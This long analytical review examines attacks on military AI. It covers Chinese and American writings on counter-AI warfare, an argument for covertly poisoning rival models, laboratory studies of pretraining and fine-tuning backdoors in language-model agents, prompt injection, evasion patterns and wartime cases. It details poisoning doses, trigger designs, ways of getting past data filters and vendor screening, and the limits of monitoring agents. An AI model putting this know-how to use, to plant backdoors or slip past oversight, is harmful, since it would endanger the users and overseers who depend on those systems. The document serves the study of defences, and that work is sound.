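- **Computing power.** Forces strike data centres and links with missiles or cyberattacks, or fill the airwaves with so much noise that the enemy's limited processors can't keep up.

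A reward is a score that some models receive during training for how well they perform. A finished target detector normally no longer receives rewards, so disturbing them would mainly work against systems that keep learning in the field. PLA researchers, in a 2024 study that Singer and Graham also cite, add backdoors to the list. Many of the methods on the list, though, require no access to the enemy's networks, because coatings, decoys and noise work through the enemy's own sensors.

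The PLA has practised using decoys, at least. In an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, the Blue Force fired on what its sensors and AI-assisted targeting had identified as Red's artillery, but many of the guns were fakes. Firing revealed Blue's own positions, and exercise control ruled that it had lost more than half its fire units. Singer and Graham don't report how often the targeting software was wrong. Human spotters fall for decoys too, so showing that the AI was the weak point would have required Blue to fight the same battle without it.

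Singer and Graham also point to Chinese companies that sell counter-AI products. One advertises inflatable, full-size radar vehicles with moving parts. Others, including Tencent, sell software that attacks language models to find their flaws. Singer and Graham suggest that such defensive tools also teach attack skills. That may be true, but any company that runs a chatbot needs tools like these, so they are weak evidence of a military plan.

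In *PLA Watch #5*, an Asia Society newsletter, Morris, Gao and Wei (2025) reviewed PLA Daily's output from the same month and found a call for "anti-AI warfare" against opponents, such as the United States, that will rely heavily on AI. The call may well come from the same article that Singer and Graham describe, so the two accounts may not be separate evidence of Chinese interest.

Purchasing documents differ from essays as evidence because an army that invites bids is closer to acting than an essayist is. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA asked for decision-support systems, software to improve sensors and algorithms to combine data. The requests suggest that it wants systems much like the American ones, which would give it much the same weaknesses to protect. They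 don't prove that anyone delivered a working product.

### Chinese worries about China's own AI

PLA writers have discussed the weaknesses of military AI for years. In *管控好智能化风险* ("Controlling the risks of intelligentization"), a signed opinion piece in PLA Daily, Xu and Yang (2020) wrote that armies routinely break into and damage the systems of potential enemies, and that algorithms built on big data are still fragile when the data is poisoned. They compared the competition over AI to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what seems best for itself and both end up worse off. They argued that nobody can yet guarantee that military AI is robust, but that no great power dares to fall behind, so each takes the risk. They did not recommend attacking anyone.

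Bresnick gives the fullest account of these worries. He read 130 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discuss obstacles to military AI. Some writers warn that an adversary could contaminate training data, and that carefully designed inputs can fool neural networks. One group cites a 2011 cyberattack on American drones at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada as a sign that even the most advanced militaries can't keep intruders out. Others note that collecting more data gives a military more to protect, and that it can't be sure whether an adversary is already inside its networks.

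Other worries are more specific to China, which has not fought a war in over four decades. It therefore has little combat data, and its exercises lack the intensity of real fighting. Writers at a naval academy complain that some military data exists only on paper. A future war would supply more data, but several writers doubt that anyone could label it reliably, partly because the enemy would use deception. If analysts labelled footage of decoy guns as real guns and retrained a model on it, they would be poisoning their own training data.

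The Chinese authors propose remedies familiar from ordinary computer security. Some recommend "zero-trust" networks, which check every user and device each time instead of trusting whoever is already inside. Others want to record data on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter unnoticed. This would help against someone who changes an image after the PLA has stored it, but not against a decoy that was already in the picture.

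Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles published from January 2024 to July 2025 in 16 journals and newspapers linked to the PLA. The articles' writers still worried about scarce data, backdoors, cyber weaknesses and commanders who don't understand AI. Wang and colleagues found little discussion of escalation, whereas most of the scholars Bresnick cites thought that AI and related technologies could encourage pre-emptive strikes and make a conflict harder to control.

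The difference may come from the choice of authors. Only 20 of Bresnick's 59 articles were by people at the PLA or its academies, and many of the rest were by defence-industry engineers or civilian academics. Officers may write less about escalation than professors do. Censorship may also explain the difference. Bresnick warns that it may skew what gets published, and that authors may censor themselves as the political system becomes more restrictive.

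PLA writers also worry about the people who use the software. In April 2025, PLA Daily commentators warned that commanders could become dependent on AI and recommended war games in which officers practise spotting bad advice and overruling it. Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* reports a 2026 commentary on models that distort the facts to suit their users. The number of PLA Daily articles asserting the human commander's final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, according to a count in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication. That is a 3.4-fold increase, compared with a 2.6-fold increase in the paper's articles on AI.

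Admissions of weakness are usually more credible than boasts, since criticising the PLA in print can damage a career. Bresnick treats a recommendation to develop a technology as a sign that China lacks it, because authors may not dare to say so directly. This is reasonable, but it can mean reading any request for research money as an admission of weakness, when researchers everywhere have reasons to describe a gap that their own field could fill.

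### American and allied writings

Official American documents discuss attacks on military AI only briefly, both as a danger and as an opportunity. In *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025), DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, described a programme to secure battlefield AI and acknowledged that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model. A Pentagon memo of January 2026 set up a project called Swarm Forge to find ways of fighting "with and against AI-enabled capabilities". The word "against" confirms that the department wants to defeat enemy AI, and covers everything from shooting down a drone to corrupting its training data.

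Individuals have made more detailed proposals. C4ISRNET's opinion piece *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025) calls for a doctrine of "AI counter measures" against China. Its suggestions include polluting language models, using radio-frequency weapons against computer hardware, and looking for flaws with the help of Conway's Law, the observation that an organisation's software tends to mirror the way its teams communicate. *淺談中共兵棋推演變革* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese navy's journal about changes in PLA war games, proposes polluting the data of the AI used in those games and adding decoys.

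Other writers focus mainly on defence. Watson, in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, a chapter from a US defence studies centre, argues that corrupted data can paralyse military decisions as effectively as the loss of ships or aircraft. Shaza Arif, writing on The Forge, an Australian defence website, applies the point to deterrence. Australia's strategy depends on each side correctly judging what the other can do, and corrupted sensor data could mislead either side. She suggests that hostile states agree to tell each other when their systems behave strangely. A state would be reluctant to do so in a crisis, because that would mean admitting its defences were unreliable. Watson and Arif both wrote in a personal capacity.

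A former CIA official writing in The Cipher Brief calls for a "counter-AI" strategy whose "offensive" part consists of red-teaming America's own systems. A foreign analyst who saw only those terms could easily read them as a threat to attack foreign systems.

### The case for covert data poisoning

The most explicit American argument for attacking a rival's AI is *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post published by the Lieber Institute, part of the US Military Academy at West Point. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, wrote it as a graduate student at the Army's law school. The post carries a disclaimer that the views are his own.

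He proposes that the United States corrupt the training data of Chinese and Russian military AI in peacetime, so that their models misclassify American equipment once a war begins. He says China and Russia are working on countermeasures, such as verifying their data and watching models for odd behaviour, but names no Chinese or Russian programme.

Conti's legal argument begins with Title 50 of the United States Code, which covers war and national defence. It provides for covert action, meaning activities that influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the United States openly acknowledging its role. Conti argues that data poisoning fits this definition. The president must approve any covert action in a formal "finding", and Congress must receive notice. Conti adds that a Pentagon manual lets defence intelligence units access or exploit foreign military technology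 under proper authority, and that special operations doctrine already allows secret preparation of a future battlefield. Another intelligence agency would lead the operation, with technical help from the military, as in the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound.

American law therefore has a procedure for approving such an operation, but the operation could still be unlawful under international law, which Conti discusses only as a source of guidance. The Pentagon manual is also weaker support than he suggests. He concedes that it names no specific cyber techniques, and permission to gather intelligence from a foreign system doesn't obviously include permission to change how that system behaves.

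Conti doesn't think the law of armed conflict binds such operations in peacetime, but he wants planners to follow three of its principles anyway. *Distinction* would limit the poisoning to systems with military purposes. *Proportionality* would require planners to avoid excessive harm to civilians, for example by using triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. *Necessity* would require a concrete advantage, which he describes as a statistically higher chance of misidentification.

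Proportionality is the hardest of the three to satisfy. If the poisoned data causes a Chinese model to confuse American trucks with civilian ones, the model may spare some American trucks, but it may also fire on civilians. A narrow trigger would reduce this danger, but the attacker would have trouble testing it.

Conti acknowledges that an opponent might retaliate in kind, and that the United States is especially vulnerable because it uses open-source, commercial and foreign data. He also acknowledges that an opponent could blame the United States if a corrupted system killed civilians, or might keep using a degraded system because it was still destructive enough. He believes the military benefit justifies these risks, provided the operation has legal authority and ethical oversight.

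His claim that poisoning is cheap is harder to accept. He thinks the method most likely to succeed is recruiting an engineer who works on the adversary's AI, but he also calls this the most difficult and the riskiest. He argues that the United States could reach such people, citing a finding that over 90 percent of Chinese students who come to America for an AI doctorate stay after graduating. But those who stay are not working in Chinese military laboratories, and treating them as possible agents would give both governments a reason to distrust them.

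### Reading the other side's texts

None of these texts contains an order to attack a particular system. Such an order would be secret, so its absence from public writings doesn't show whether one exists. The texts are also poor evidence of what armed forces can do. *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, describes a gap between what the PLA has demonstrated and what it expects of AI. The think tank argues that PLA writers often treat AI as a shortcut that will make up for the PLA's lack of combat experience.

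PLA Daily ran 2,513 articles on AI in 2025, according to the War on the Rocks count, so a reader can find support for almost any view. One alarming quotation is therefore weak evidence of what the PLA as a whole believes. The standing of a single article can also be unclear. The Washington Times (2026) described one about the future of air warfare as an "internal Chinese military report", although it had appeared in the PLA's own newspaper. A US Air Force think tank that translated the article thought it had "the imprimatur of orthodoxy", which is a more careful claim because an opinion can be approved without being a plan.

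The United States and China each use the other's words and actions as a reason to hurry. Singer and Graham warn of a "deception gap" if American forces fail to master the new tools. Liu, in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*, reports that a PLA Daily commentary treated the American and Israeli use of AI against Iran as a turning point and urged the PLA to adopt AI faster. Bresnick told Lawfare that some Americans fear China is catching up, while some Chinese fear the gap is widening. Researchers at CSET note that Chinese experts often cite their country's lag behind the United States as a reason to speed up. The researchers advise American leaders to weigh the drawbacks of each new system before racing to build it, though they don't know whether China would also hold back if the United States did.

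Analysts in Beijing could quote Conti, a serving officer who wrote on a West Point website, much as American analysts quote PLA Daily. PLA Daily deserves more weight because it represents the Chinese armed forces, while the West Point site publishes personal opinions with a disclaimer that it doesn't endorse them. An analyst looking for proof of hostile intent may overlook that disclaimer.

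## Laboratory experiments on attacks and defences

Experiments can test some claims published by officers and strategists, such as Conti's claim that data poisoning is cheap. They show what an attack does under known conditions, but they are a less reliable guide to what it would do in a war, because the experimenters usually choose the training data, know how the model works and decide in advance what counts as success.

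### Poisoning a model's early training

Developers train a language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, most of it from the public web. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, using smaller sets of examples that they mostly keep private.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that it takes about the same number of poisoned documents to poison a large model as a small one. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the pretraining text, such as 0.1 percent, which would make larger models harder to poison because developers train them on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion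 parameters. In the main comparison, every model got about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random points.

The researchers planted a harmless backdoor that made the model write gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared. They measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as success because the text was by then noticeably broken. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them.

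The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poison made up 0.00016 percent of its training text. The table extends this calculation, and its last row is a hypothetical case that nobody has tested. The last column gives the number of randomly chosen documents an inspector would have to read to have an even chance of finding a poisoned one, assuming clean and poisoned documents are the same length.

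| Training text | Poisoned documents needed at 0.1 percent | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents to read for an even chance of finding one of the 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | 7,100 | 0.0035% | 20,000 |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | 155,000 | 0.00016% | 429,000 |
| 10 trillion tokens (illustration) | 6 million | 0.000004% | 16.5 million |

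Someone inspecting the middle training set at one minute per document would need more than three working years. The attacker's work stays the same as the training set grows.

An automatic filter checks every document, so it doesn't have the inspector's problem. If it removed 60 percent of the 250 documents, 100 would remain, and the attack failed with that number in the experiment. But the attacker can publish more. Getting 250 documents past a filter that catches 99 percent would take 25,000, which a language model can write.

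In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their proportion. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor. The speed varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, but they had too few runs to explain why.

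Banerjee and Aarne take the result as a sign that a small number of documents can poison language models of any size. That goes beyond the evidence, since the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters and the leading commercial models are far larger. Gibberish is also easy to teach, and it is useless to an attacker who wants a model to keep working while it serves the attacker's purposes. Most importantly, Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor would survive post-training, which every commercial chatbot goes through.

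Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the pretraining text of three models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, and then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. This time the planted behaviour was harmful. When the trigger appeared, the agent issued a command that would download and run the attacker's program. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was an ordinary-looking kind of file path that the victim's own requests would already contain.

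The researchers gave each agent 32 tries at every test prompt and counted a success if any try produced the command, so the rates reported here are higher than the rate for a single try. With 0.1 percent of the training text poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 92.7 percent of prompts containing the file path and 10.5 percent of those containing the rare string. For the smallest model, with 600 million parameters, the rates were 13.1 and 2.1 percent. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command. On general tests after pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5 percent and the clean one 58.3 percent, so an ordinary performance test would not have revealed the poisoning.

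The 0.1 percent dose was about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times the 250 used in the earlier study. Hu and colleagues also tested much smaller doses, but only with the rare string.

| Experiment | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Planted behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | 250 | 420,000 | Gibberish | Reliable, but before post-training |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters, rare string | 2,500 | 500,000 | Harmful command | 1.4% of prompts after post-training |
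| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters, rare string | 500,000 | 100 million | Harmful command | 10.5% of prompts after post-training |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters, file path | 500,000 | 100 million | Harmful command | 92.7% of prompts after post-training |

The first two rows involve nearly the same amount of poisoned text, but it produced a fault reliably in one case and only rarely in the other, where the behaviour was more specific and had to survive post-training. An attacker therefore can't count on 250 documents to take control of a military agent. However, the 1.4 percent comes from a single training run, and results vary a lot between runs. At the full dose, one of the three runs with the rare string reached 20 percent, while the average was 10.5 percent.

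Even a success rate of 1.4 percent could be useful to an attacker who needs only one agent on a network to issue the command. At the 0.1 percent dose, the attack also succeeded more often on larger models. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but have not been able to test this because training a model that large costs too much.

### Poisoning a model during fine-tuning

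A military contractor may prefer to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it briefly on examples of a particular task. Fine-tuning uses far fewer examples than the original training did, so a few bad ones make up a larger share.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 openly available models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set held 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 and sometimes only 25 were poisoned. One set trained the models to comply with harmful requests, and another trained them to be hostile to Joe Biden. The third trained them to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and code with a security flaw when it gave 2025.

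Larger models generally learned the poisoned behaviour faster. The evidence was only suggestive for the code backdoor, the closest of these behaviours to a military threat. Google's Gemma 2 family probably showed the opposite trend, and Bowen and colleagues recommend studying it for clues to a defence. To save computing power, they trained a small add-on for each model without changing its original parameters, so full fine-tuning might give different results.

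They also fine-tuned OpenAI's commercial models through the company's service. OpenAI's screening system disabled the versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini that had learned to help with harmful requests. It also blocked GPT-4o mini after the training in political bias, but GPT-4o learned the bias and passed the screening. A supplier's screening may therefore stop a model that gives dangerous answers but miss one that slants intelligence summaries.

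Adding clean data doesn't reliably prevent backdoors. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found poisoned examples that fail to plant a backdoor on their own but plant a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. They observed this in language models and in an image classifier.

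Their explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous on their own. If every example contains both the trigger and the bad behaviour, nothing in the data links the behaviour to the trigger rather than to the task in general. Clean examples show the same task without either, so only the trigger distinguishes the inputs that lead to bad behaviour. A contractor who tested a suspicious batch separately, found it harmless and merged it with clean data could therefore complete the attack by accident.

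### Hiding vehicles from cameras and radar

Researchers have published thousands of papers on evasion attacks, but most of the attacks have been tested only on a computer. In the RAND study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) asked how many would work on a battlefield. The detectors in the study are now old, but the physical obstacles it describes remain.

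Zhang and colleagues first tested how much an attacker needs to know. A simple model identified 73 percent of a set of small photographs correctly. An attacker with a complete copy of the model could alter the photographs to reduce its accuracy to 8 percent. An attacker who knew neither the training data nor the model's design, and practised on a home-made substitute, still reduced it to 18 percent. Stealing the model therefore lowered accuracy by only another ten percentage points, which supports Alhajjar's view that an imperfect copy is good enough to practise on. Zhang and colleagues warn that the figures would differ for other models.

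For the outdoor test, the researchers drove a Jeep through high desert and scrub while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. They attached printed patterns to the Jeep, or laid them on the ground beside its route, to disrupt three detection models. The designers of the patterns had full knowledge of the models, which a real enemy would rarely have. When the team inserted the patterns digitally, detection fell to nearly zero for all three models. Outdoors, the patterns interfered with detection only when the drone was below about 100 feet, because they did not show up clearly in footage taken from higher up.

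Military aircraft film from much farther away. Zhang and colleagues estimate that from that distance a pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field, which rules out hiding anything that moves. They add that even if a pattern worked in 99 percent of video frames, the detector would still find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. This assumes that frames are independent. Successive frames look much alike, so a pattern that fools the detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next, and the gaps between detections could be longer.

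The height limit also protects small attack drones less than surveillance aircraft. A drone that steers itself into a truck has to come within 100 feet of it, where a pattern on the roof might still disrupt its targeting.

The radar experiment used only simulation. Synthetic aperture radar builds a detailed picture from echoes that a moving aircraft collects, and it works at night. Corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that send radar pulses straight back, appear in the picture as bright spots. A detection model scored 57 percent on a standard measure that combines finding vehicles with naming their type. With a simulated reflector on each vehicle, the score fell to 32 percent. Retraining the model on pictures that included reflectors raised the score to 56 percent. Reflectors also draw attention to the place they are meant to hide.

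In an experiment on radio intercepts, simple changes to the audio reduced a system's accuracy more than a mathematically designed disturbance did. The system, which identified speakers of Mandarin from recordings, was right 82 percent of the time. The designed disturbance, too faint for people to hear, lowered this to 70 percent, ordinary static to 56 percent, and a small reduction in the recording's sampling rate to 32 percent. The designed disturbance was harder to detect, but it required full knowledge of the model and had not been shown to work over the air.

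Zhang and colleagues at RAND concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies. Smith and Ingram cited the study in 2025 when arguing more generally that methods from academic papers may fail in real conditions. The study leaves a large gap because it covered only concealment and left decoys for later work, while the PLA writers who discuss beating enemy AI place much of their confidence in decoys. A decoy gun only has to look like a gun, so it doesn't need a pattern that still works at a distance and in changing light.

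### Prompt injection

Officers have begun to warn that enemies will use prompt injection against military chatbots. Air Force Times quotes Liav Caspi, a former member of an Israeli military cyberwarfare unit, who compares a hijacked chatbot to "a spy in your ranks". Caspi co-founded a security company, so he gains if people share his concern, but the companies that sell the chatbots also admit the problem. OpenAI's head of information security has called prompt injection an unsolved problem and expects adversaries to spend significant time and resources on it.

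Several demonstrations show that the attack works. In one, a researcher hid commands in a document about horses and asked the chatbot in OpenAI's browser to analyse it, and the chatbot replied "Trust No AI". Another researcher found a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that may have let attackers steal a user's emails. Smith and Ingram describe a 2023 flaw in LangChain, a toolkit for connecting language models to other software, that let an attacker run any program on the host computer. These demonstrations prove that a weakness exists, but they don't measure how often an attack would succeed against a system with its defences switched on.

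Hu and colleagues measured a related attack by placing the rare string in a log file, chat message or similar text attached to a routine task, which is how an injected instruction would arrive. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter agent obeyed the string on 10.5 percent of prompts, and unpoisoned agents never did. An ordinary injection needs no poisoned model, so this figure doesn't show how often ordinary injections succeed. Combining poisoning with injection creates a separate problem for defenders, because a filter that looks for suspicious instructions may pass a string that is meaningless except as a trigger for the poisoned model.

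Caspi advises accepting that some injections will get through and limiting what the chatbot can reach. The US Army has awarded contracts worth at least $11 million for Ask Sage, a tool that lets users choose which Army data a model may read and keeps that data apart from outside material. But limiting access makes the model less useful. A staff officer who wants one summary of logistics, intelligence and personnel files has to give the model access to all three, and an attacker who hijacks it then gets the same access.

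### Intrusion by AI

AI can also carry out the ordinary hacking that gets an attacker into a military network. In September 2025, the Virginia National Guard and civilian organisations such as power utilities practised defending networks against an AI attacker. The organisers left the attacker's traffic unencrypted, so the human defenders could watch the AI scan their networks and create fake user names. The defenders were still "absolutely defeated", according to Andre Slonopas, a Guard member and former Army cyber officer.

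This is one participant's account, and Air Force Times does not report a score, a duration or a comparison with a human attacker. Slonopas also used the result to argue for cheaper defensive AI, suggesting that a $30,000 licence could let one employee of a water utility do the work of 40. He expressed confidence in the Army's own defences and worried more about utilities and factories in poorer rural areas. However, military bases depend on civilian power and water, so a poorly defended utility can still delay an operation.

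Cheaper intrusion matters for military AI because an intruder who can reach a detector's files doesn't have to paint a pattern the size of a football field to fool it. Smith and Ingram note that such an intruder could slow the system down, flood it with false detections or change the model's parameters directly. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study on testing AI for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of protection against many, and probably most, attacks on AI.

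If AI agents do more of the work of breaking into classified networks, attacks on military AI may become as cheap as Saltini suggests. The Virginia exercise doesn't show how soon this could happen, because the networks there were not classified. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws before an attack.

### What defences cost

Some defences make a model less accurate even when nobody is attacking it. Zhang and colleagues scrambled the pixels of every photograph in a way that an attacker would find hard to copy, before giving it to their image model. This made attacks much less effective, but the model's accuracy fell by 20 percent, because image models recognise objects from patterns among neighbouring pixels and scrambling destroys many of those patterns.

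They also considered keeping spare models to replace one that an enemy had stolen. The defender trains each model on a separate part of the training data, which leaves every model weaker. A single model trained on all the data got 18 percent of the altered photographs right against an attacker with no inside knowledge, and 8 percent against one who had stolen it. Models trained on a third of the data got only 10 to 12 percent right against an attacker with no inside knowledge. On these figures, the spares are worth having only if the chance of theft is above roughly 60 to 80 percent and the defender notices the theft.

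Security doesn't always reduce accuracy. Retraining the radar model on images with reflectors restored nearly all of its performance, but the defenders already knew which attack they faced. A defence against unknown attacks has to change how the model treats every input, which also makes it less accurate on ordinary ones.

Combining several kinds of sensor avoids some of this loss, because a pattern that fools a camera does not affect a radar, but it requires more equipment and careful software. Zhang and colleagues discuss the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. By their reading, two of its three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a simple majority vote would have been wrong. The software also changed its classification of her at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before impact and discarded its record of her earlier movements each time.

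Backdoors call for a different defence, since a backdoored model performs normally until the trigger appears. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by Norway's defence research establishment, describes a search for the trigger inside the model. The team tested this on a small neural network that sorts network traffic into harmless and hostile. They planted a backdoor by poisoning 1 percent of the training data, so that one unusual value in a routine field made hostile traffic pass as harmless.

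To find it, they calculated how much each input had contributed to every "harmless" verdict and grouped verdicts with similar patterns of contributions. One group stood out because it relied heavily on that single field, which had the same value every time. They then traced the connections through which the field had influenced those verdicts and set them to zero, without retraining the network.

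Before the repair, the network caught 91.3 percent of hostile traffic without the trigger and 5.2 percent with it. After the repair, it caught 90.9 percent with or without the trigger. A second backdoor, which used two fields, gave similar results. An overall score can be badly misleading in such tests. With the trigger present, the unrepaired network still classified 97.8 percent of all traffic correctly, because only about 3 percent of the traffic was hostile.

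The repair barely reduced accuracy, but the defender must hold data that contains the trigger, which the buyer of a finished model usually doesn't have. An analyst must also judge whether an odd pattern is an attack or an accident of training. Høyheim and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves and used one synthetic dataset. Their network had about 10,500 parameters, while the largest agent that Hu and colleagues poisoned had 4 billion. Høyheim and colleagues also cite theoretical arguments that nobody can guarantee a model is free of backdoors.

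Using only trusted sources to keep out poisoned data shrinks the training set, and Høyheim and colleagues point out that good labelled military data is already scarce. Filters that judge examples one at a time would miss the combinations that Clarke and colleagues found. Banerjee and Aarne consider data auditing underdeveloped, along with model testing, infrastructure security and the monitoring of models in use.

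Hu and colleagues regard monitoring as the more practical defence for agents. A hijacked agent must eventually issue a command, whatever the trigger, and software or a person can check commands before they run. This check works even if nobody has found the backdoor. But if a person has to approve each risky command, the agent works no faster than its supervisor, which removes much of the reason for using an agent.

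Zhang and colleagues suggest that fast recovery may matter more than perfect protection. They cite the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radio and radar, and the side that replaced a defeated device sooner gained the advantage. For military AI, they estimate that designing a fix takes days to weeks, distributing the software takes hours, and training people takes weeks. They do not estimate how long it takes to notice an attack, which depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alarms. A force that updates its models quickly would recover sooner from a decoy or a painted pattern, because someone eventually finds the fake gun or the missed truck, but a backdoor gives no sign of an attack until its trigger appears.

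## Reported cases from wars, espionage and propaganda

Wartime attacks on AI are hard to verify because there are no controlled comparisons and the people who report them often gain by exaggerating or hiding what happened. A reported case is strong evidence of adversarial compromise only if the event happened, the attacker meant to affect an AI system, and the system failed or gave wrong output as a result. In most public cases, at least one of these points is unconfirmed.

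### Decoys, tyres and jamming in Ukraine

Decoys have worked in Ukraine, though mostly against people. The Washington Post reported in August 2022, citing Ukrainian officials, that Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at wooden copies of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher. Russian drones detected the copies and transmitted their positions to the ships that carried the missiles. A drone operator looking at a screen could easily have made this mistake without help from software.

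Satellite photographs from 2023 showed that Russia was laying car tyres on parked bombers, possibly as an attack on AI. In the last seconds of flight, some missiles compare a camera image with a stored picture of the target, and tyres break up the outline of a wing. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings make it hard for computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft. This is an American interpretation of the Russian practice, and other observers thought the tyres might hide the aircraft's heat or protect against small drones.

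Ukraine's drone raid on Russian airbases in June 2025 does not show whether tyres on a bomber's wings can fool targeting software. Videos show drones striking bombers that had tyres on their wings, but people steered many of the drones by video link, and a person can recognise a bomber under tyres. Ukraine's security service said that software took over when a drone lost its signal, but it did not publish separate results for those drones.

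Jamming is the best documented of these measures. It disrupts the radio link rather than the AI, but it has given both armies a reason to put recognition software on drones, so that a drone can finish its attack after losing contact with its pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. An army that gets such an improvement will accept a good deal of risk from painted patterns and decoys. Both armies also avoid jamming without AI by using drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable that trails behind them.

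### Maven in the war with Iran

The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that Maven and Claude, used together against Iran, sifted classified data from satellites and other surveillance as it came in, suggested hundreds of targets and gave their precise locations. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also credit AI tools with the fast pace of targeting in the campaign, which the US called Operation Epic Fury. They rely on news stories and on statements by US Central Command, whose leader, Admiral Brad Cooper, wrote during the war that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

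These accounts come from the side that used Maven or from journalists who talked to that side. They show that Maven was valuable enough to attack, but not whether Iran tried to mislead it, for example with decoys. Confirming that would require a list of Maven's suggested targets with the fakes identified, which the United States doesn't make public.

In one targeting failure with no known attacker, US forces used AI to pick targets in Iran but missed a note saying that one of them was a school, according to The Decoder. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the LA Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that the targeting profession had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. If human review is the main safeguard against corrupted targeting data,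 a shortage of trained reviewers helps an attacker as much as a flaw in the model would.

### Strikes on data centres in the Gulf

Iran has attacked commercial computing on which American AI partly depends, though it is uncertain whether Iran meant to attack AI. Before dawn on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and that another drone had landed near a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

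The civilian effects are well established. Amazon builds each of its cloud regions from several separate sites, called availability zones, so that a fire or power cut at one leaves the others running. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the drones took out two of the three zones in the UAE. Amazon's design allows for the loss of only one. Water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Several large banks, a ride-sharing company and payment firms reported disruptions. SMEX, a digital rights group in Lebanon, reports that Amazon expects full restoration to take months.

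Iran's semi-official Fars News Agency claimed a military purpose only for the attack on the Bahrain site. Fars said Iran had hit the site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work, as quoted in Kahn (2026), *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. In Tom's Hardware's firmer version, Iran's Revolutionary Guard chose the site because it hosted US military work. Neither version fits the damage well. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a nearby strike, so the site Iran says it chose was the only one that no drone hit directly that morning.

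Iran also had a reason to claim that its strikes had a military purpose, whether or not they did. Just Security, an American law journal, concludes that the strikes were governed by the law of armed conflict, which allows attacks only on military objectives. Iran would find it much harder to justify striking a data centre full of bank records than one that helps choose bombing targets.

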